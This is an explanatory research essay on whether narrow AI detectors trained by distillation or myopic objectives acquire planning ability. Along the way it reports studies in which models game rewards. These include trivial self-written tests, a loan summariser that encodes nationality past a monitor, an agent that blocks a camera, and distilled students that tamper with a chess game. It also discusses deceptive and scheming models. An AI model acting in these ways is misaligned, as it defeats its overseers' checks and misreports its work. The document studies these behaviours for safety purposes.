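Jenner and colleagues also found that one of Leela's attention heads often passes this information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. They set to zero the single number that controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

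Finally, they trained a simple formula to predict the third move's destination from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they applied the same method to a network with random weights. This accuracy shows only that the information is present, but the other two tests show that Leela uses it.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests and found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. Leela also seems to compare alternatives. In positions with two good move sequences, disrupting the later part of one often made the network more likely to begin the other.

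Neither paper establishes how the look-ahead works. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and selected difficult puzzles, in which look-ahead is most useful. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or matches elaborate patterns. Leela's network also learned by copying the choices of a search program, so its look-ahead may come from that copying. But *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a planning mechanism in a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a search program to copy.

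This kind of look-ahead falls well short of long-horizon agency. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues tested receives only the current position, so it can't carry a plan over from one move to the next. It has no knowledge beyond chess and no way to act outside the game. A detector's look-ahead would be more worrying because it would concern purchases, permits and inspectors. Whether a detector developed any would depend on the task, since looking ahead helps a lot in predicting a smuggler's next purchase but not at all in checking orders against a list.

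A developer might not notice it, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its earlier layers favours the right move. The look-ahead worked normally, but the last layers overrode it because they are biased toward safe moves, and the winning move was usually part of a sacrifice. Weakening that bias let Leela solve 71.7% of the puzzles. The part of the network that estimates who is winning had rated the right move above the one Leela chose in 97% of cases.

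Someone who judged Leela only by its moves would conclude that it couldn't solve these puzzles. A narrow detector might similarly fail a planning test but still contain usable look-ahead, so its developers would also have to examine its internal activity. This may be easier with a small, specialized model than with a large, general one.

### Specialists and unfamiliar cases

A detector matters most in new situations. Weather forecasting offers much evidence on how narrow models handle these, because several were trained only on a few decades of past weather. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), they generally compete well with physics-based models on extremes like those in their training data. They have had more trouble with record-breaking weather. In a test on about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and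 wind from 2020, a leading physics-based model beat three of them at nearly all forecast lengths. In another study, a model trained on data without strong tropical cyclones struggled to predict the most powerful ones.

Newer work disputes how general this weakness is. The models that did badly each gave a single forecast, and their training favoured an average of the possible outcomes, which understates extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested models that produce a range of forecasts, and these missed far fewer heat records than the physics-based system. *Beyond the record* (2026) argues that a fair test should check whether a forecast gives a record a meaningful probability, even if its average stays within the historical range. A detector should be judged the same way, because investigators need to know about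 a 20% chance of a weapons project.

Narrow models can also transfer what they learned from one region to another. Two of them forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest amount in their training data for the region. The review reports that they probably drew on similar storms elsewhere. A detector trained on front companies in the electronics trade might likewise recognise them in biotechnology. A detector trained without any examples of front companies would be in the same position as the model trained without strong cyclones.

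Unlike storms, which don't react to forecasts, people who write malicious software try to avoid detection. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and general detectors of such software. The main narrow detector was a set of decision trees, trained on one month of files, that used fixed properties such as a file's size. The general model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which read reports of what each file did when it ran on an isolated computer.

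In a sample of 1,000 files, Gemini caught 96.2% of the malicious ones but flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. Over the following year, the decision trees caught 93.6% of malicious files and flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones. The difference in false alarms matters a great deal when malicious files are rare. If 1,000 files in a million were malicious, the trees would catch 936 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, while Gemini would catch 962 and raise about 88,000.

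The trees did worse as attackers changed their methods. The trees missed less than 5% of files from familiar families of malicious software for most of the year, but about 15% by the end. In the first month of testing, they missed half of the files from families that were absent from their training data.

Saul and colleagues then had Gemini write simple detection rules based on 4,307 malicious files, and discarded every rule that flagged any of 7,006 harmless files. With Gemini deciding the uncertain cases, this system missed only 24% of the files from new families in that first month, and its performance held fairly steady all year. Combining the trees, the rules and Gemini gave the best results, catching 96.4% of malicious files with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%.

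The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trees and Gemini received different information about each file. But a narrow neural network that learned from the same reports as Gemini also got worse over the year. Saul and colleagues think general knowledge explains the difference. In an earlier dataset, for example, the word "Spotify" appeared only in reports on malicious files, so a narrow model would treat it as a warning sign. A general model has learned that Spotify is a music service. Gemini might also have seen some of the test files in its training data, but rules written and tested on files from 2026 caught 93.9%, almost the same as before.

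General models have also done well against specialists in other fields. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3% on questions about experimental evidence, while four science specialists averaged 25.0%. The models also differed in size and training, so specialisation may not explain the gap. *ELBench* (2026) found that general models matched or passed two education specialists within months, through ordinary updates. Those specialists had started as general models, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained from scratch. It does suggest that a developer who wants the best detector available will be tempted to use a general model.

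### What fine-tuning would have to teach

Training from scratch suits matching best. A matcher needs frequent updates, but these can work well. When Saul and colleagues retrained the decision trees every month on a small number of newly labelled files, the share of malicious files the trees caught rose from 93.6% to 95.8%. Such updates require a steady supply of confirmed cases, which exists for malicious software and payment fraud but not for secret weapons programmes.

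An attacker who stole a matcher would still have to teach it almost everything needed for planning, including which actions are available, what each leads to, how other people respond, and how to accept a goal as input. The attacker would do better to download an open language model that can already plan.

The matcher might still learn faster than a network with random weights. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) tested this with recordings of people's pulses. One general model was initially no better than a random network at interpreting them, but after 2,000 steps of training on pulse data it was ahead on about 12 of 15 tasks. The typical gain was only 4.6%, so an advantage like this would save an attacker little work.

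Training from scratch on detection alone is much less promising for inferring hidden plans, because a network that learned to infer them might also have learned to plan. Fine-tuning would then mainly have to teach it to choose actions instead of recognising them, which might take little data. Training only on detection would limit the subjects the network could plan about, but the remaining subjects would include the most dangerous ones.

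A network could learn the third task, investigating, through reinforcement learning that rewards it for each scheme it eventually uncovers. But such delayed rewards would teach it to plan, even if it were trained only on detection data.

For harder cases, the rules Gemini wrote suggest a new way to build a library of known schemes. A general model could write thousands of small tests for signs of a covert project, and the detector would only run them. Gemini's rules, used without its judgement, still caught 94.2% of malicious files, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. Developers could check new rules against the records of ordinary companies, which are plentiful even though covert projects are rare. Like any such library, this one would miss schemes its author hadn't thought of.

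## Does distilling a general model into a specialist leave planning behind?

A developer could have a general model judge millions of case files rather than write rules, then train a smaller student to give the same judgements. This would ease the shortage of examples, since the teacher can label as many cases as the developer can collect or invent. Small experiments suggest that a student trained from scratch doesn't pick up abilities that its teacher has but never shows. The harder problem is that judging hidden plans well may require planning, and in chess a student has copied much of its teacher's planning.

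### What the student learns to copy

A teacher's output is a probability for each possible answer. The usual loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

Here *p*(*y*) is the teacher's probability for answer *y*, *q*(*y*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the teacher assigns a 67% probability to a covert project and the student assigns 17%, the loss is 0.67 log(0.67/0.17) + 0.33 log(0.33/0.83), or about 0.61. If training raises the student's probability to 60%, the loss falls to about 0.01.

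A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so distilling one means averaging this loss over every position in a text. The student then learns from the teacher's second and third most likely tokens as well as its first.

### Same answers, different hidden abilities

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaves exactly as if it lacked an ability really lacks it. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until almost no difference remained. A third model, which started from random weights, learned to match the same outputs.

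All three models now responded to Korean in nearly the same way. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each of them on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten different learning rates, and recorded the best recovery an attacker could have achieved. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the never-exposed model.

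They found the same pattern in arithmetic, in models with 300 million weights. The wanted abilities were addition and subtraction, and the unwanted ones were multiplication and division. Arithmetic is closer to planning than facts about viruses are, because it is a skill. But the multiplication problems used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 400 possible problems, so a model could have memorized many of the answers as facts.

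A real developer wouldn't have a never-exposed model to copy, so Lee and colleagues instead used models treated with gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU. They distilled each into a student with random weights, using the original training text. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and some came close to the never-exposed model. The method needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it.

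The arithmetic student resisted relearning less well when its teacher had been trained with RMU rather than entropy maximisation, because the RMU teacher was poorer. After entropy maximisation, the teacher still answered 80% of addition and subtraction problems correctly and only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 62% and 6.8% after RMU.

The starting weights matter more than the distillation. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) trains a model to match a copy of itself instructed to act as if it had forgotten something. This protects against users who remove the instructions, but the bilingual model's quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning could still bring the knowledge back.

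### Adding noise before distillation

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise of the kind that developers use to start a new network, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. Take a weight of 0.50, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of −0.20. The damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.19. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone can be enough.

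The unlearned model is then the teacher, and the damaged copy trains until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material or has gone through the training data once. A higher α makes the result more resistant to relearning, but the repair takes longer. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably in the language experiment, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. At its strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation.

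The results were less impressive on an existing model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, to remove knowledge about biological and cyber weapons. The model became more resistant to relearning that knowledge, but its score on a general exam fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the model too little, since distillation used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

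### Why a fresh student can leave an ability behind

Training changes a student's weights only in ways that bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. The bilingual model could match an English-only teacher by suppressing its Korean predictions in its last few layers, for example, and once the outputs matched, the loss created no pressure to remove the Korean ability in its earlier layers. The student with random weights had no Korean ability to suppress, and copying the teacher's useless predictions on Korean text didn't teach it any.

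This explanation applies only to abilities that make no useful difference to the teacher's outputs. If a teacher that can plan is used only to train a student to recognise spam, the student probably won't learn to plan, because planning doesn't change the teacher's answers. But planning can change the teacher's answers when the task is to judge whether a set of purchases belongs to a covert project. If the teacher works out what a smuggler would need next, its verdict partly reflects that calculation, and the student can lower its loss by learning to do something similar.

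### Copying a planner's results

Chess engines plan by searching through possible moves and replies, so they are good teachers for testing how much planning a student model can copy. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years.

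They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict each estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network scores every legal move and chooses the one with the highest score, without trying out any replies. Almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't play well just by remembering the positions it was trained on.

The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2713 with the time limit used to label the data. By the usual rating formula, that 414-point gap means the network would score about 8% against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. It found the whole winning sequence in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish.

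Later networks have narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million weights on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. Without search, it rated 2466, compared with 2299 for the network by Ruoss and colleagues, and used about a third as much computation per move.

A network might achieve this by learning very good rules of thumb, or by doing some of the look-ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of weights and found that one with 8 layers solved 79.5% of a set of puzzles, while one with 2 layers solved 54.7%. The difference is consistent with a step-by-step calculation through the layers, but doesn't prove that one takes place.

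The evidence from Leela is more direct. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that a recent Leela network learned by predicting how often a search program had examined each move and who won the game. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside another network from the same project. A student can therefore develop some planning of its own after copying only the results of a teacher's planning.

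### What the copies still lack

The chess network has no record of its earlier moves, so it can fail to finish a game it is completely winning. In such a position, it may give several moves the same top score. It might choose a move that wins in five, then switch to a different winning method on the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the leading moves in these positions. The network had copied good estimates of each move's distant effects, but it couldn't follow one plan from move to move, as long-horizon agency requires.

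Copied planning also adapts poorly to new situations. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves, then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of the engine. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. It came last in Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king. It still made legal moves about 99% of the time in Chess960 and 96% in Horde, so it had learned the rules better than how to adapt its strategy.

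The weakness was less obvious against human opponents. On Lichess, the network's ratings in Chess960 and standard chess were almost identical, at 1571 and 1550. Mészáros and colleagues think this is because people also rely on familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches from scratch in every position.

This limit would make a detector safer but less useful, because the student might miss new kinds of scheme that its teacher could work out from scratch.

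### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things unrelated to the task. Alex Cloud and other researchers reported in 2025 that a model could pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, for instance, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, then fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" much more often than before.

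In the original experiments, this largely required the teacher and student to come from the same base model. A short calculation shows why shared starting weights help. Let the student start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that produced the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

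Δᵀ(*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, the first step therefore never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for many other reasons, and the calculation no longer applies.

The effect extends beyond preferences to skills. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, show that a small network can learn to recognise handwritten digits by copying its teacher's outputs on pure noise, if the two share starting weights. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to count letters, then fine-tuned a student model on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated requests. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

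In another experiment, they taught the teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task that could not have appeared in pretraining. After training on word lists and everyday answers, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student copied the teacher's probabilities, and a student trained on the words alone explained none of the variation.

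Distillation can also pass on habits of behavior. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat in a chess task, where cheating meant tampering with the game, and trained students on number sequences the teacher generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A detector distilled from a general model with the same starting weights might likewise inherit some of the teacher's planning, even if no verdict depended on it.

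Giving the student different starting weights is a sensible precaution, but later experiments show that it doesn't always prevent transfer. Dubiński and colleagues saw no transfer of letter counting to a model from another family, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect between families. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none, while a Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%.

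In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition most thoroughly, using small models whose training they could control. In tests with number sequences, 97% of students that shared a base model with their teacher developed a stronger preference than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

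Different weights no longer helped when the students copied the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Students acquired the preference whether or not they shared a base model with the teacher, with no consistent difference in strength. The text mentioned no animals, but the teacher's probabilities included one for each animal's name. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the loss, the effect fell sharply, and in one test between models of different sizes it almost vanished. So in that test, the preference had passed mainly through outputs a developer could identify and remove.

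Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set, and often when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a smaller model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found it nearly absent in one of three models. More data can strengthen the effect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured trace of a teacher's trait grew about fourfold as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples. A detector's training set would probably be far larger.

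### Verdicts and action sequences as training targets

A developer can reduce accidental transfer by showing the student less of the teacher's output. Tang and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so copying a teacher's probabilities over a 500-token document would mean matching about 25 million numbers. A verdict is a single number, and if the developer rounds it to one of 128 levels, it carries at most seven bits of information. That leaves little room for unrelated traits in each example, though small traces could add up over millions of examples.

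Rounding the general model's verdicts doesn't keep the planning they depend on out of the specialist. Ruoss and colleagues rounded a chess engine's estimates to 128 levels, and their network still learned to play like a grandmaster. Small networks trained on the engine's estimates also played better than those trained to copy its moves, solving 83.3% of puzzles compared with 65.7%. This was largely because each position supplied about 30 estimates but only one best move.

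The subject of the verdict therefore matters more than its length. The chess estimates rate a possible move by its distant consequences, so anyone can use them to play by choosing the move with the highest score. The equivalent for smuggling would be a score for how likely an order is to help a group finish its weapon undetected. A detector needs a score for how likely a record of past orders is to belong to a covert project, which is a poorer guide to action because it doesn't rate consequences.

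Software around the student can still add planning. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that another chess network, ChessLFM, gained about 310 rating points when a search program used its outputs to look ahead, though each move took about 30 times as long. Monroe and colleagues describe how Leela's developers use such gains to improve their networks, by repeatedly training the network on the results of its own search. A developer who improved a detector's labels this way would add planning in every round of training.

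Training a student to copy whole action sequences is much riskier. A transcript of an investigation might show the teacher opening a lease, noting that the tenant has no employees, checking who pays the rent, and leaving one supplier until last to avoid alerting it. A student trained on such transcripts would learn which action to take next, given a goal and everything done so far, and so would learn to stick to a plan, which the chess network couldn't do. In Men and colleagues' crafting world, even a modest share of long examples in the training data gave models some ability to complete long tasks.

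The teacher's written reasoning exposes the student to more planning than a verdict does, but less than a transcript. An explanation of why three orders look suspicious may describe how a smuggler would split up a purchase and sequence the parts, so a student that learned to write such explanations would be practising planning. The developer could instead train the student to mark which records raised its score, which would give investigators the evidence they need without requiring the student to write about what someone should do next.

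### How a developer could distil and test a detector

The developer would have to choose between an ordinary teacher and one with planning unlearned. Lee and colleagues' results favour unlearning first, but a teacher that can no longer plan could also be worse at judging new schemes. The safest course may be to train one student from each teacher and compare them. Both students should start from random weights and have a different design from their teachers, to make subliminal learning less likely.

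A student with random weights also can't read, and it would learn what an invoice means only slowly from verdicts alone. The students in Lee and colleagues' language experiment learned English by matching a teacher's predictions over a large body of text. A detector that learned to read this way would also learn how plans in that text continue. A separate general model could instead convert each file into a table of dates, goods, amounts and owners for the student to judge. The working system would then still include a general model, but its only job would be to fill in tables that people can check against the files.

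To test whether the student is useful, the developer would need confirmed cases that the teacher hadn't labelled, because a student that agrees perfectly with its teacher also repeats its mistakes. The developer should also leave entire types of scheme out of the training data, such as every case involving a free port. If the student matched the teacher on familiar schemes but did much worse on the missing type, it would have copied the teacher's conclusions but not the ability to work out new ones.

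The developer could test how much planning ability carried over by fine-tuning the distilled detector on long tasks from a world like Men and colleagues' and measuring how quickly it relearned to plan. A comparison network of the same design could be trained only to match orders against a list, then fine-tuned the same way. If the detector learned the long tasks from far fewer examples, it had probably learned something useful for planning from the verdicts. A small difference would be more reassuring, but only about the kinds of planning tested.

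The developer could check for subliminal learning by planting a harmless quirk in the teacher. In a similar experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that copied its outputs on number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the others. The developer could train a detector's teacher to give lower scores to companies named after rivers, then leave all such companies out of the distillation data. If the student also gave them lower scores, it would be learning more from the teacher's verdicts than the developer intended.

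## Do short-sighted training objectives produce short-sighted systems?

A developer could also leave a model's abilities alone and change the training rewards so that looking ahead never increases them. This removes some of the model's incentives to scheme, but it doesn't make the model short-sighted, because a model can learn to look ahead from immediate rewards, or may have learned to before this training began.

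In reinforcement learning, developers usually train a system to maximise its *discounted return*, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current action, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. When γ is 1, a reward counts in full however late it comes, and when γ is 0, only *r*₀ counts, so the objective is myopic.

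Suppose a detector notices a small covert project. It can flag the project now for a reward of 1, or let it grow and flag it two steps later for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, so the detector learns to let the project grow. With γ = 0, waiting is worth nothing and the detector flags the project at once. The two choices are worth the same when 3γ² = 1, or γ ≈ 0.58.

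A low discount factor gives weaker protection than a discount factor of zero, because a large enough later reward can still outweigh an immediate one. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 3 that arrives two steps later is worth only 0.75, less than an immediate reward of 1, but a reward of 5 would be worth 1.25. The developer can prevent this by cutting off the sum of rewards after a fixed number of steps, so that later rewards don't count however large they are.

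### Myopic training and myopic thinking

The discount factor is part of the training procedure and doesn't limit how far ahead the finished model can calculate. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger therefore distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, meaning short-sighted thinking. They argue that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and they admit that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

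Xu and Hubinger's main example is a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 points in the next episode (an episode is one complete attempt at a task). An agent that optimizes only for its current reward should press it. They want agents that press it reliably, because refusing means giving up reward now for more reward later. A deceptive model makes the same trade when it behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal afterwards.

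But an agent could refuse to press the button even if it cares only about the present. It might reason that its earlier self thinks exactly as it does. If it presses, its earlier self probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refuses, its earlier self probably refused, and it ends up with 0.

Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose the button instead takes 10 points from every agent that exists after step 1,000. If an agent doesn't know which step it is on and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects that pressing the button will lose it more than the 1 point it gains. By similar reasoning, a model that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave deceptively even if it doesn't care about the future.

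Xu and Hubinger suggest designing agents that never reason in these ways. But such agents would do worse in many situations, so they might have a reason to turn themselves into agents that do reason this way. An agent could also have the wrong myopic goal, such as never pressing the button. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

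### Where a myopically trained system can get its foresight

Imitation is the simplest way for a short-sighted training objective to produce a system that plans ahead. Pretraining scores a language model one word at a time, but the model still picks up planning from the people whose words and actions it learns to predict.

Xu and Hubinger see some safety in an agent that myopically imitates people. For example, it would never give someone an overly simple plan to make that person easier to imitate later. But the agent copies whatever foresight the person has, so an accurate imitation of a smuggler plans as well as the smuggler.

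The reward can also train foresight into a system. Suppose an analyst scores each of the detector's reports by guessing how much it will help an investigation over the next six months. The score arrives immediately, so γ can be 0. The detector still scores higher if it can infer what the analyst expects to happen in those six months, so training will strengthen any look-ahead that helps it do so.

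For example, the chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates learned to choose moves with good long-term effects without ever receiving a later reward.

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that short training episodes that aim to produce long-term optimisation make a model more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode, just as long episodes do. For a detector, what the score measures therefore matters as much as when it is given. It is much safer to ask the analyst whether a report was correct than whether it will lead to a good outcome.

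The remaining source is selection. Developers usually train several models, compare them and build on the best. Even if each model was trained with γ = 0, a comparison that covers a longer period favours models whose earlier actions happened to help them later.

### Incentives to change one's own future inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of selection. They were concerned about a system that recommends news articles and is rewarded for predicting what users will click. It can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The paper calls the second effect *auto-induced distributional shift* because the system shifts the distribution of its own inputs. An incentive to cause this shift may exist but stay hidden, meaning that the system learns nothing from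 it.

To find out which training methods reveal the incentive, they built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous choice. Its reward depends on both choices:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but one point less in the next. An agent trained with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time, and with ordinary training the agents almost always did.

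The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations then often learned to cooperate, even though each agent was still training with γ = 0. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have higher scores when the method compared them, so it copied them.

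The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. The learner had to guess two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other became exactly zero in the next round and so was easy to predict. Ordinary learners did not exploit this, but learners under population-based training often guessed above 0.5, which made their current guess worse and the next round easier.

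Cooperation could also appear without any selection. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeats its last choice, so it learns about cooperating mostly from rounds that follow cooperation, where the reward is 0, and about defecting mostly from rounds that follow defection, where the reward is −½. Its estimates can then rate cooperating about as highly as defecting. This resembles the argument about the button, except that the agent uses simple statistics instead of reasoning about an earlier self.

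In their most realistic experiment, a simulated recommender showed articles to users, which increased the users' interest in similar articles and affected which users came back. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. If that pattern holds more widely, a better detector would be more likely to find such an incentive.

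To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefited a different agent. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most settings, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. The rotation didn't work well for the recommenders.

A detector's developers could create this problem without using population-based training. Suppose they run ten versions in different regions for a year and keep the one with the most confirmed cases. A version that tends to overlook a project's first small orders might win, because large projects are easier to confirm. None of the versions has to intend this. The developers could avoid it by scoring every version on the same archive of closed cases, which no report can change. (A related proposal is to train a model to ignore the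 effects of its own predictions.)

### Rewarding each step for how promising it looks

Pure myopia has an obvious cost. A detector that must open several records before it can reach a verdict earns nothing for opening the first, so a myopic objective gives it no reason to investigate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way round this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, who could be a person or another model, scores how useful each step looks for the future, and training maximises the total for that step alone:

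*r*(MONA) = *r*(immediate) + *r*(approval)

MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a system to take the first step because it passes the later reward back to earlier actions. MONA doesn't pass the reward back, so the first step has to earn approval on its own.

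Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In each, they used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA and varied only the optimisation horizon.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write tests that were easy to pass. For example, when asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better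 programs.

In the second environment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

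The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone in its decision. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never caught this. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But it can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues took the approval scores from a policy that pushes in one box without touching the camera. Blocking the camera doesn't help such a policy reach its goal, so that step earned no special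 approval.

In the released data for a neural network trained on this task, by the end of ordinary reinforcement learning the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid from one step to the full 50. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough for good behaviour, and the agent began to block the camera as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still did the task without cheating over a range of horizons. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons were safe.

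Limiting an agent's horizon doesn't always keep it from following a long-term strategy, however. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, picks the second path and ends with −91. A short-sighted agent can therefore start on a long-term strategy by luck, and the same could happen with a harmful strategy whose first step looks good.

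### What the overseer lets through

MONA isn't meant to remove a system's ability to plan. In the example of the growing project, a purely myopic detector flags the project at once for a reward of 1. If an overseer thinks waiting is wise and gives it an approval score of 2.43, a detector trained with MONA waits. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval for each step equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect from there, MONA produces a policy as good as the best one that full-length optimisation could find.

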